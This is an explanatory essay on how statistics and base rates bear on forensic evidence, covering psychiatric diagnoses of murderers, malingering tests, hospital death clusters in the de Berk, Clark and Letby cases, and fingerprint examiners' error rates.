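Lewis and colleagues argue that a malingerer in their series would have had to plan a murder years ahead and then feign symptoms in preparation for the trial, which they rightly call highly unlikely. The argument is convincing for anything that someone wrote down before the crime.

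Much of the evidence, however, came from investigations that defence lawyers had started, including sworn statements from relatives of people who faced execution. A relative could exaggerate, or remember an odd mood as a change of personality after learning what the psychiatrist was looking for. Donald Klein, in a letter to the journal, objected that readers could not tell which data came from records made before the subjects' legal troubles, and urged the team to open its files to other researchers. In *Dr. Lewis and Colleagues Respond*, Lewis agreed that this might be useful but said that publishing thousands of pages of sensitive material would cost too much. She added that in at least nine of the 12 cases, hospital records, neglect petitions or police records of parental brutality predated the crimes.

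That answers the question about abuse in nine cases. It does not show how many subjects had trances, memory gaps or changes of voice on record before their arrest, and the diagnosis depends on those signs. The early handwriting samples help with ten subjects, but only if people without the disorder seldom vary their signatures as much, and the paper includes no figure for that.

A diagnosis can also be wrong without malingering, because a person may have real symptoms of another illness. Lewis told Psychiatric News that the disorder resembles schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and some epileptic seizures, and that she had undoubtedly misdiagnosed cases of it as seizures. A psychiatrist could also make the opposite mistake and diagnose the disorder in someone who has one of these other conditions. According to the paper, none of the other illnesses produces the combination of amnesia with changes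 in voice, manner and handwriting. If so, the combination is much better evidence than any single symptom, though a rival diagnosis may still be more likely if it is far more common.

### The dispute over the diagnosis itself

Some psychologists doubt Lewis's view of the disorder. She accepted the posttraumatic model, in which a child who suffers unbearable abuse walls off the experience, and the separated parts develop into personalities. Under the sociocognitive model, people learn from therapists, films and books to present themselves as having several personalities, often without intending to deceive. Lilienfeld, Sarbin and colleagues (1999) defended the sociocognitive model against a critic, arguing that treatment plays an important part in producing the disorder and that the evidence linking it to child abuse is weaker than the critic had implied.

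The history of the diagnosis gives sceptics some support. *Dissociative Identity Disorder and the Law* (Kabene, Balkir Neftci and Papatzikis, 2022) reports that doctors recorded fewer than 50 cases between 1922 and 1972, and that the total had reached 20,000 by 1990. An illness caused by child abuse would be unlikely to increase so fast unless doctors had previously missed nearly all of it. Those who accept the diagnosis think that is what happened. Lewis suspected that psychiatrists still overlook it in violent men, whom they label antisocial.

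Her 12 subjects are hard to explain under the sociocognitive model, because they did not know of the diagnosis and most had shown signs of it long before any therapist could have suggested it. But the team asked each subject in detail about trances, lost time, and different names and voices, and spoke with at least one other personality in every case. The early trances and imaginary companions could have been real even if the fully formed personalities emerged partly in response to such questions. A recording of each first interview, scored by psychiatrists who did not know the purpose of the study, would have helped to show how much the questions contributed.

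Even those who accept the disorder disagree about how its memory gaps work. In the letter *Multiples*, Kenneth Nakdimen argued that the memories of abuse are not lost, because other personality states have always had them. Lewis agreed, but pointed out that the patient usually has no access to them, which looks like amnesia to the clinician. A defendant's denial of abuse is therefore weak evidence either way.

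Kabene and colleagues found no consensus on whether people with the disorder are responsible for their crimes, and the courts have not settled the question. Even a correct diagnosis would therefore leave a defendant's legal responsibility open.

### When a valid sign is usually wrong

Even if everyone agreed on what the disorder is, and its signs really were more common in people who have it, a diagnosis based on those signs could still be wrong more often than right. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen explained why in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They complained that people who published psychological tests almost never reported base rates, so nobody could tell whether a test did better than a guess based on past experience.

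Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, restates their main rule, which follows from the formula for positive predictive value. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when

base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) > false positive rate ÷ sensitivity

Meehl's example is a test that catches 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a hospital where 10% of patients have brain damage. A flagged patient is more likely than not to have brain damage only if the ratio of patients with brain damage to patients without it is greater than the ratio of the test's false positive rate to its true positive rate. Here the first ratio is 0.11 and the second is 0.19, so a flagged patient probably has no brain damage. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have brain damage, is 37%.

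Meehl and Rosen's military example uses a questionnaire to identify recruits who will adjust badly to army life. It flags 55% of these recruits and 19% of the rest. The results for 10,000 recruits, 5% of whom will adjust badly, are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will adjust badly | 275 | 225 | 500 |
| Will adjust well | 1,805 | 7,695 | 9,500 |
| All recruits | 2,080 | 7,920 | 10,000 |

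The questionnaire is valid in the sense that a recruit who will adjust badly is almost three times as likely to be flagged as one who will not. But only 275 of the 2,080 flags, or 13%, are correct. The army would make the right decision for 80% of recruits if it rejected everyone flagged, compared with 95% if it accepted everyone.

With this sensitivity and false positive rate, more than half of flags are correct only when the base rate exceeds 26%. The questionnaire's usefulness can therefore depend on which outcome it is meant to predict. *Psychological Screening of Recruits Prior to Accession in the US Military*, a textbook chapter, reports that 11% of enlistees between 1982 and 1993 left within six months and that 31.7% did not complete their first term. If the questionnaire predicted both outcomes equally well, 26% of its flags would be correct for early departure and 57% for failure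 to complete the term.

The same arithmetic applies to Lewis's interviews. If they detect 90% of people with the disorder and the base rate is 1%, most of her diagnoses are correct only if she wrongly diagnoses fewer than about 1 in 110 of the others. If the base rate is 14%, the top of the range for psychiatric patients, that limit rises to nearly 15%. Her referrals were unusual people, so their base rate was probably above 1%. The selection that makes her series a poor estimate of the rate among all murderers therefore also makes each of her diagnoses more credible.

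A test can also do more harm as it becomes more sensitive. Meehl imagines a change to an index of schizophrenia that lets it detect an extra 20% of patients with the illness but raises its false positive rate by 5 percentage points. In a clinic where a tenth of patients have schizophrenia, the change would produce 20 more correct diagnoses and 45 more wrong ones per 1,000 patients. He also describes an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 people over eight years without a single suicide. By the rule of three, the suicide rate there was at most about 1 in 1,700. Even at that rate, a sign as accurate as his test for brain damage would be right about 0.3% of the times it predicted a suicide.

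Meehl's rules for overall accuracy count both kinds of error as equally bad, and he notes that anyone who disagrees can weight them. The weighting can reverse a decision. Vrieze (2016), in the lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives the example of a patient with a 1% risk of suicide. If missing a suicide is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stay in hospital, the doctor should admit the patient, although 99 of every 100 such admissions will be unnecessary. A defence lawyer whose client may be executed could reasonably investigate a diagnosis that has a 10% chance of being right, but it would be wrong to tell a jury, on the same evidence, that the client has the disorder.

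According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive value. Even if nearly everyone with a disorder has memory gaps, most people with memory gaps may not have the disorder. The mistake has persisted, and *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree when they interpreted test results.

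### How unusual is one person?

Psychologists often support a diagnosis with test scores, such as those from a memory test, and have to say how unusual a defendant's score is. Well-known tests have norms from thousands of people, but if the defendant's age, language or background is unusual, the only suitable comparison may be a small group that the assessor has tested.

Suppose ten comparable people have a mean score of 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the defendant scores 60. The simplest method is to divide the difference of 40 by 15, which puts the defendant 2.67 standard deviations below the mean. On the normal curve only 0.4% of people score lower. But this treats the mean and standard deviation of ten people as if they were those of the whole population. John Crawford and David Howell proposed a better method in 1998:

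t = (x − mean) ÷ (s × √((n + 1) ÷ n))

Here x is the person's score, s is the standard deviation of the comparison group and n is its size. The square root allows for error in the group's mean. The assessor then looks up t in a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has thicker tails than the normal curve, which allows for error in the standard deviation. In the example, t is −40 ÷ (15 × 1.049) = −2.54. With nine degrees of freedom, the estimated share of people who would score lower is 1.6%, four times the figure from the normal curve.

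| Size of comparison group | Estimated share scoring below 60 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 0.6% |
| Very large (normal curve) | 0.4% |

The 1.6% is uncertain because the comparison group had only ten people. A 95% interval for the share who score below 60 extends to about 10%. Both figures also assume that scores follow a bell curve far out in the tail, which ten people are too few to check.

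The 1.6% is also not the probability that the defendant is healthy. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people like the defendant have a memory disorder, and half of those who have it score below 60. In 100,000 such people, about 50 with the disorder and 1,600 without it would score that low. The defendant would then have about a 3% chance of having the disorder, even though the score is rare.

### Many tests on one person

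Assessors usually give more than one test, and the more they give, the more likely a healthy person is to fail at least one. If each of five independent tests wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, a healthy person's chance of passing all five is 0.9^5, or 59%, so 41% fail at least one. With 20 such tests, 88% fail at least one.

This changes the meaning of the defendant's score of 60, which may have been the lowest of 20 independent results. About 28% of healthy people would have at least one result that extreme among 20. An assessor who reports only the lowest score creates the same kind of selection effect as a search through 100,000 stored forensic samples.

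A healthy person's scores can vary widely from test to test. David Schretlen and colleagues reported in 2003 on 197 adults in a study of normal ageing, each with 32 scores from 15 tests. For two-thirds of them, the gap between the highest and lowest score was more than three standard deviations. After the researchers removed each person's best and worst scores, 27% still had a gap that large. A lawyer who cited the gap between one weak score and one strong one as a sign of brain damage could have made the same argument about most of these volunteers.

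An assessor can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one failed test. The table below is for five independent tests given to a group in which 10% of people are true cases. Each test catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of other people.

| Rule for a positive result | Others wrongly flagged | True cases caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 failure | 41% | 99% | 21% |
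| At least 2 failures | 8% | 91% | 55% |
| At least 3 failures | 0.9% | 68% | 90% |

The assessor has to fix the rule before seeing the scores, because a rule chosen afterwards can be set to give the desired answer. The figures also hold only if the tests are independent, which is uncommon. If all five tests always agreed, three failures would be no more informative than one. Vrieze adds that the correlation between tests may differ between people with and without a disorder, so an assessor cannot simply use the correlation found in a study of healthy volunteers.

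Tests of malingering have the same base-rate problem as the diagnoses they are meant to check. A common one is the F scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire. The scale counts answers that few people give, and a very high score may mean that someone is exaggerating. Vrieze tabulates results from a 1998 study by Arbisi and Ben-Porath, in which a cut-off of 90 flagged every exaggerator but also 32% of honest patients. At a base rate of 45%, 72% of those flagged were exaggerating, but at 16% the figure fell to 38%, so most of those flagged were honest.

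Raising the cut-off to 100 increased the predictive value at the lower base rate to 50%. The scale then classified 84% of people correctly, the same accuracy an assessor would achieve by assuming that nobody exaggerates. With the cut-off of 90, it classified 74% of people correctly, which is worse than not using it. An honest defendant with a severe and unusual illness is also especially likely to give unusual answers, so a high score may be weakest as evidence of malingering in the cases where the court most wants an answer.

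### What a forensic report can say

The American Psychological Association's *Specialty Guidelines for Forensic Psychology* (2013) advise assessors to look for information that tests plausible rival explanations, avoid relying on a single source, and corroborate important facts when they can. They do not require assessors to state a probability. One would be hard to justify in a case like those in Lewis's series, because neither the base rate among such defendants nor the interview's false positive rate is known.

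The assessor can still state the diagnosis as a clinical opinion and name the criteria behind it. A useful report would then list the evidence by date and separate records from before the crime from statements relatives made after the arrest. For each alternative, including malingering, schizophrenia, epilepsy, drug use and suggestion during the interview, it would show which observations fit the disorder better and which fit both equally well. Childhood abuse belongs in the report for its own sake, but many people on trial for murder may have been abused, whether or not they have the disorder. Meehl used the term "Barnum effect" for descriptions that seem accurate only because they are true of nearly everyone in the group.

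For test scores, the report should give the number of tests and the number of abnormal results, the comparison group and its size, and the rule the assessor chose beforehand. "One of 20 scores was in the lowest 2%" is far more informative to a court than "the defendant's memory was in the lowest 2%".

The assessor's own series belongs there too, since a court may otherwise assume that the diagnosis is either routine or unheard of. Lewis could have written that she had examined about 150 murderers, most of them at the request of defence lawyers, and had diagnosed the disorder in 14. She could have added that she found outside documentation of symptoms for 12 of the 14, that she had not searched the others' records for the same signs, and that no second psychiatrist had assessed the whole series without knowing her conclusions. A prosecutor would have used those last two admissions against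 her, but they would have helped the jury judge how far to rely on the diagnosis.

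## Clusters of deaths taken as evidence of murder

The murderers Lewis examined had certainly killed someone, but when several patients die on a hospital ward, it may be unclear whether there was a crime at all. Prosecutors sometimes offer the number of deaths as evidence of a crime, arguing that so many on one nurse's shifts cannot be a coincidence.

A Dutch court accepted this argument against Lucia de Berk, a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill et al., 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), de Berk's colleagues had been gossiping for months about her troubled childhood and striking personality when a child in her care died suddenly in 2001. Hospital officials picked out eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious, and the search then spread to other places where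 she had worked. In 2003 the court sentenced her to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempts.

### Where 1 in 342 million came from

The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, whether chance could explain the number of incidents on Lucia de Berk's shifts. An incident was any event in which a patient needed resuscitation, whether or not it succeeded. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, reproduce the data he used.

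| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents on her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

Elffers assumed that every shift on a ward had the same chance of an incident, whoever was working, and that incidents were independent of one another. The incidents then fall on shifts like cards dealt from a shuffled pack. If a ward has N shifts and I incidents, the chance that exactly L of them fall on a nurse's S shifts is

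C(S, L) × C(N − S, I − L) ÷ C(N, I)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At the children's hospital, the chance that all eight incidents would fall on de Berk's 142 shifts was 1 in 9 million. Elffers knew that he was looking at her because of those eight incidents, so he multiplied the chance by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, which gave about 1 in 335,000. For the other two wards he calculated the chance of at least as many incidents as she had, without this correction. The data give 1 in 73 for ward 41 and 1 in 14 for ward 42. He multiplied the three results together and got 1 in 342 million.

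Multiplying the three p-values was a mistake, because it makes a nurse look more suspicious the more wards she has worked on. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. A nurse with an average record has a p-value of about one half on each ward, so the product for three wards is about 1 in 8. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* that after 100 wards the product would be extremely small.

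A standard remedy, Fisher's method, asks how often three p-values would have such a small product by chance. For a product x, the answer is

x × (1 − ln x + (ln x)² ÷ 2)

After the correction, the average nurse's 1 in 8 becomes 66%, which is unremarkable, and Elffers' 1 in 342 million becomes about 1 in 1.6 million. Correcting this error alone would therefore have left a number that still sounded conclusive. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) gives the corrected figure as 1 in 1,000, but the three p-values above do not produce that.

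The assumption that nurses are interchangeable made much more difference. Doctors told Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong that it was true, and nurses told them that it was not. An event becomes an incident only when a nurse decides to call a doctor, so a cautious nurse may record more of them. Some nurses also work more night or weekend shifts, or care for sicker patients. To allow for this, the three statisticians gave each nurse her own incident rate, drawn from an exponential distribution whose average was the overall rate of 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts. A nurse working 201 shifts would then have m = 3.13 incidents on average, and the chance of k or more is

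(m ÷ (1 + m))^k

For 14 incidents this is 0.021, or 1 in 49. If all nurses had the same rate, the corresponding Poisson calculation would give 1 in 183,000, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the differences between nurses.

The figure of 1 in 49 also depends on an assumption about how much incident rates vary among innocent nurses. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong call the variation modest, but under their distribution two nurses picked at random would differ at least twofold two-thirds of the time, and at least tenfold 18% of the time. With half as much spread (a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is half its mean), the chance of 14 or more incidents falls to about 1 in 720. The answer depends mainly on this variation, which nobody had measured.

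### Someone wins the lottery

Elffers multiplied by 27 to try to account for a selection effect. De Berk had come under investigation because of her record, so the same record could not serve as a fresh test of her guilt.

Suppose that an innocent nurse has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being on duty for a cluster of deaths as striking as hers. In a country with 200,000 nurses, 20 years contain 4 million nurse-years, so four such clusters should occur by chance. The probability of at least one is

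1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^4,000,000 = 98%

An expert at any of the four trials could truthfully say that the nurse had a one-in-a-million chance of such a record. If that were enough to convict, four innocent nurses would go to prison.

The probability that a cluster resulted from murder depends on how many murderers produce similar ones. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a medical professional is a serial killer at around one in millions. If there is one killer per 2 million nurse-years, and every killer produces such a cluster, the same 20 years would contain two guilty nurses and four innocent ones with similar records. Each of these six nurses would have a one-in-three probability of being guilty before considering other evidence.

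People accept this reasoning for lotteries because they know how many tickets there are. When a California couple won two lotteries on the same day, at estimated odds of 1 in 26 trillion, nobody seriously claimed that the lotteries were rigged. Green and colleagues also give the example of 1,000 events falling at random over a year. There is a 93% chance that at least one day will have eight or more events, although the chance for any particular day is below 1%.

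It is hard to decide how many nurses to count, and no calculation can settle the choice. Elffers counted the 27 nurses on one ward, but the same thing could have happened on another ward or in another hospital and led to the same kind of investigation. Counting 100,000 nurses with similar chances would turn the 1 in 9 million for the children's hospital into 1 in 90. Meester and colleagues compare the choice to asking whether a lottery winner's street, city or province was lucky.

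They avoid the choice by discarding the data that had aroused suspicion and testing only the Red Cross Hospital, where de Berk had worked earlier. The table below shows how each approach changes the number.

| Calculation | Chance of a record like hers |
|---|---|
| Elffers' figure | 1 in 342 million |
| All wards pooled, equal rates, no correction for selection | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Elffers' three p-values, combined by Fisher's method | 1 in 1.6 million |
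| All wards pooled, nurses' rates vary | 1 in 49 |
| Red Cross Hospital only, wards pooled | 1 in 260 |
| Red Cross Hospital only, wards kept separate | 1 in 45 |

The last two rows use three shifts for de Berk on ward 41 because investigators later found that she had worked three there rather than one. Keeping the wards separate matters because she worked mostly on the ward with more incidents. Meester and colleagues admit that the result "still leaves one uneasy". A chance of 1 in 45 justifies looking further, but it is a very poor reason to imprison someone for life.

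### How a death becomes suspicious

All these calculations assume the counts are correct, but they were not. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado report that people who already believed they had a serial killer on the ward compiled the children's hospital data in a hurry. They had no formal definition of an incident and relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew what the investigators were looking for. They left out events outside de Berk's shifts because they did not consider them "unexplained", and moved some events from one shift to the next. One incident first attributed to her was no longer counted as an incident after it turned out to have happened while she was on holiday. Several medical experts explicitly gave her presence as their reason for calling an event inexplicable.

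The data showed no incidents in the 887 shifts at the children's hospital that de Berk did not work. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong calculated how the chance of her record would change if investigators had missed some incidents in those shifts. One missed incident would raise it from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million, and four would raise it to 1 in 30,000. Eight, an error rate below 1%, would raise it to 1 in 1,900.

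Biased classification can also produce apparent evidence of murder when nobody was murdered. In a hypothetical example from Green and colleagues, a ward treats 1,000 patients a year. Deaths rise from 100 to 200 because of staff shortages or sicker patients, just after the arrival of a new nurse who harms nobody. If experts call 10% of deaths suspicious in both years, the count of suspicious deaths goes from 10 to 20. If knowing about the nurse leads them to call 5% suspicious before her arrival and 15% after it, the count goes from 5 to 30. If suspicious deaths were equally likely in both years, a split at least as uneven as 10 and 20 would arise by chance about one time in ten, and a split at least as uneven as 5 and 30 would arise about once in 45,000.

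There is some experimental evidence that experts do this. Itiel Dror and colleagues gave forensic pathologists the same hypothetical autopsy findings with different background details. The pathologists were more likely to rule the death a homicide if the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Critics replied that the carer's identity is relevant to a pathologist's decision. That may be so for a death certificate, but when a court will weigh the suspect's presence as evidence, a pathologist who has already taken it into account causes the court to count it twice.

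The remedy is blind classification. A case manager who knows the whole story gives pathologists and toxicologists the records and specimens they need, but withholds the suspect's name and the staff rota. The experts record which deaths they consider suspicious before anyone compares their list with the rota. American forensic pathologists have opposed such restrictions, arguing that any detail may be medically relevant and that only they can tell which details are. But a rota seems irrelevant to the cause of death unless one already suspects somebody on it.

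Even an accurate, blind count can mislead if a suspect's shifts differ from other people's. In one hospital whose records researchers examined, most deaths occurred in the morning, when the most nurses were on duty. A conscientious nurse who checks patients often will find more of them in trouble. De Berk had earned a promotion to harder work, and around the same time managers began to move babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward. In a second example from Green and colleagues, the apparent link between a nurse and deaths has a p-value of 0.017, which rises to 0.378 once the analysis allows for her many morning shifts.

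### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even a correctly calculated p-value measures only how likely the deaths would be if chance alone were responsible. A jury needs to know how likely it is that chance was responsible, given the deaths. Treating the p-value as the probability that the defendant is innocent is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. It is the same mistake as reading a screening test's false positive rate as the probability that a flagged baby is healthy.

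Elffers avoided this mistake, and told the court that de Berk might have been a poor nurse, worked harder shifts, or been set up by someone else. The court's 2003 judgment referred to the probability that a nurse "coincidentally experiences" so many incidents, which can be read as either making the mistake or avoiding it. Meester and colleagues say the appeal judges certainly made the mistake while questioning the two of them who testified for the defence.

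The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to calculate the probability that de Berk was guilty, which the judges needed. He started with odds of 1 in 100,000 that she was a murderer and multiplied them by how many times more likely each piece of evidence was if she was guilty than if she was innocent. He used ½ for her refusal to confess, 50 for toxic substances in two patients, 7,000 for the cluster of incidents and 5 for a diary entry about a "compulsion". This gave odds of 8.75 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 90%. Meester and colleagues object that he had to invent nearly every number, but his calculation still helps show what the case depended on. Without the toxicology, the probability drops to 15%, and the cluster alone would give about 7%.

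The appeal court said in 2004 that its verdict against de Berk involved no statistical calculation of probability. It considered one or two murders proven by medical evidence, then treated the other deaths as murders because it held that so many incidents on her shifts could not be chance. The court was still making a statistical argument, but without a number that experts could challenge. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, after new medical evidence undermined the toxicology in the death that had started the case. The judges attributed the deaths to medical errors and praised the nurses, including de Berk.

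### Two rare explanations

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons about a year apart, at 11 and 8 weeks old. In November 1999, a jury convicted her of murdering both, by a majority of 10 to 2 (Court of Appeal, *Clark, R v*, 2003). The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome, is an infant death that remains unexplained after a full investigation.

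*Beyond reasonable doubt* (Joyce, 2002) traces the figure of 1 in 73 million to a study of infant deaths in England. The figure is the square of the study's estimated risk of one cot death, about 1 in 8,500, for a baby in an affluent, non-smoking family with a mother over 26. Squaring is correct only if one cot death in a family leaves the risk of another unchanged. The mathematician Ray Hill estimated from the same study that a sibling's risk was 10 to 22 times the average. Joyce combined a risk of 1 in 1,303 for any first baby with about 1 in 100 for the next, and got a risk of 1 in 130,000 for two cot deaths in a family. At that rate, five families a year in England and Wales would lose a second baby this way, but a charity for bereaved parents heard of only one or two, so her estimate may be somewhat high.

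The larger problem was that the jury had nothing to compare the number with. Two babies had died, and every explanation for that was improbable. What mattered was how much more improbable one was than another. If the choice is between two cot deaths and two murders, the odds in favour of cot deaths are the product of three ratios:

- the frequency of single cot deaths divided by that of single infant murders
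- the chance of a second cot death after a first, divided by the chance of a second murder after an undetected first
- the probability of the medical and other evidence if both were cot deaths, divided by its probability if both were murders

Hill compared the likelihood of a single cot death with that of a single infant homicide. There were about 30 infant homicides a year among 650,000 births, or 1 in 21,700, which by the account in Cosmos makes a cot death about 17 times as likely as a homicide. For two deaths, Joyce assumed that double murders were a tenth as common as single ones and calculated a probability of just over two-thirds that both deaths were natural. She offered this only as a rough demonstration that the statistics did not favour guilt. The trial judge had told the jury that the statistics "do seem compelling".

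Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, disputes these estimates in detail. Some deaths recorded as cot deaths are undetected murders, and recorded murders are so rare that reclassifying even a few cases changes the ratios greatly. If 10% of recorded cot deaths were murders, the first ratio would fall from 16.4 to 5.6. Sesardic also quotes many specialists who believed that cot deaths do not run in families, and argues that a sibling's risk is at most about four times the average. By contrast, a parent who has killed one baby without being detected still has care of the next.

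The disagreement depends on a number that nobody can observe, the share of parents who would kill a second baby after killing one undetected. With Hill's figures, double murder becomes as likely as double cot death only if that share is between 13% and 28%. With Sesardic's, 1.7% is enough. Sesardic's criticism is therefore serious, and population statistics alone can neither clear nor convict Clark. But it does not justify the way the prosecution used 1 in 73 million, because even a correct probability for two cot deaths cannot be interpreted without the probability of two murders.

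Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The second succeeded in 2003, mainly because the defence had not received microbiological results from one of the babies at the time of the trial.

### The Royal Statistical Society's advice

Green and colleagues make eight recommendations for investigations of suspected medical murder, including blind classification. They also recommend that a panel of experts independent of both the suspect and the hospital guide the investigation, because managers may find it easier to blame a nurse than their own decisions. Such a panel might also find causes that neither side has thought of. Investigators in Toronto suspected a nurse after a cluster of baby deaths, and new latex parts in feeding equipment emerged only later as a possible explanation. When deaths rose on an English neonatal ward, a statistician found the date of the increase, and a doctor recognised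 it as the date the ward changed its milk formula supplier.

For the same reason, investigators should identify other factors that could have raised the death rate, and measure their effects, before attributing the increase to a person. The report also recommends that they consult professional statisticians and use only qualified ones as expert witnesses. Experts should state the size of an effect along with its p-value, because a real doubling of risk from 5 in 400 patients to 10 in 400 would not be statistically significant. They should explain what a p-value means, and judges should consider instructing juries about it. If an investigation has gone badly, the court should hear from independent statisticians and perhaps from experts on cognitive bias. Finally, the report recommends joint training for lawyers and statisticians.

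The report accepts that a cluster of deaths can be evidence of murder. Doctors first noticed Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner, because so many of his patients died. The police found too little to charge him at first, but later discovered altered wills, false medical records and lethal doses of sedatives, and a jury convicted him of 15 murders. In the case of Jane Bolding, an American nurse, an epidemiologist testified that if only chance were involved, the probability of so many cardiac arrests among her patients would be about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge had excluded a coerced confession, which left prosecutors with almost no other evidence, and he acquitted her. Green and colleagues add that it counts in the suspect's favour if a careful search finds no other evidence where some would be expected.

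### Lucy Letby

The case of Lucy Letby, a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, has raised these questions again in England. She is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. As of late 2026 her convictions stand. The courts twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024 (Henrys, 2026, *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld*). In January 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided not to charge her over nine more infants because the evidence did not meet its test. An independent prosecutor later upheld the decision for the six whose families had asked for a review.

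The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts, received a preliminary application from Letby's lawyers in February 2025. The Justice Gap's *CCRC publishes timeline for Letby application* (2026) quotes a statement in which the commission confirmed that a review was under way and stressed that guilt or innocence was a matter for the courts. Letby's barrister says that 26 experts have written 31 reports for the commission showing that nobody murdered the babies, according to The Justice Gap's *CPS says no charges against Lucy Letby in relation to further allegations*. No court has accepted that conclusion. In September 2026 the chair of a public inquiry found a "complete failure" to protect the babies at the hospital, as CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026) reports, but the inquiry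 examined the hospital's conduct, not whether the verdicts were sound.

Letby's prosecutors answer statistical critics by saying that their case did not rest on a probability calculation. That distinguishes it from de Berk's first trial and from Clark's trial, and the rarity of the cluster matters little if the medical evidence shows deliberate harm to each baby separately. But the Dutch appeal court in de Berk's case also said that it had used no such calculation. A cluster can still influence a verdict through the choice of which deaths and collapses to call suspicious. The test is whether doctors who did not know when Letby was on duty would have chosen the same cases.

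The dispute has since widened to other prosecution experts. In November 2026 Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review of her convictions, citing reported clinical safety concerns about Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution witness, and an alleged failure to disclose those concerns (IBTimes UK, *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns*, 2026).

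## Rare false identifications by fingerprint examiners

Researchers can test fingerprint examiners against known answers. They collect prints, record whose they are, ask examiners which ones match, and count the mistakes. Nobody could check the medical experts in the nurse cases this way, because the parties disagreed about whether there had been any murders.

Fingerprint examiners had long told courts that their method did not make mistakes. Then in 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent American lawyer. An FBI review committee recommended a large test of examiners, which the FBI ran with Noblis, a non-profit research company. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the results.

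The 169 participants were practising examiners with a median of ten years' experience, and most were volunteers. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints on a computer, from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair contained a latent print, which is a mark left unintentionally on an object, and a print taken from a known person. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs (mated pairs) and from different fingers in 224 (nonmated pairs). To make the nonmated pairs difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the latent ones.

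Examiners first decided whether the latent print was good enough to use. If it was, they could answer that the prints came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the comparison was inconclusive. In 4,083 comparisons of a usable latent print with a print from a different finger, five examiners made six false identifications. Wrong exclusions were much more common. They occurred in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners made at least one.

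Ulery and colleagues found six false positives in 4,083 comparisons and reported a rate of 0.1%, rounded from 0.147%, or 1 in 681. PCAST reviewed the study in 2016 and reported a rate of 0.17%, or 1 in 604, for the same six errors. Its rate was higher because it excluded 455 comparisons that examiners had judged inconclusive, which reduced the denominator to 3,628.

### What an inconclusive answer counts as

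PCAST argued that juries should hear the error rate among conclusive answers, because those are the answers that prosecutors use against defendants. It gave the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct results in 1,000 tests. Reporting a false positive rate of 1% would be accurate but misleading, because every conclusive answer is wrong.

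However, leaving out inconclusive answers can also distort the rate. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, examined a test of firearms examiners, some of whom never excluded a bullet on the basis of its individual markings, which some laboratories forbid unless the examiner has the gun. When these examiners compared bullets from different guns, almost all their answers were inconclusive, and the only conclusive ones were errors. Their false positive rate was 0.4% counting all comparisons and 100% counting only conclusive ones. The 100% results mainly from their reluctance to exclude anything.

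A court can avoid both distortions by hearing two rates: the share of mated pairs that examiners identify and the share of nonmated pairs that they identify, with inconclusive answers included in each denominator. The first rate divided by the second is the Bayes factor for an identification. If the method in PCAST's example also identified only 1% of true matches, its Bayes factor would be 1, and its identifications would be worthless as evidence. PCAST's version is safer if jurors will hear only one number.

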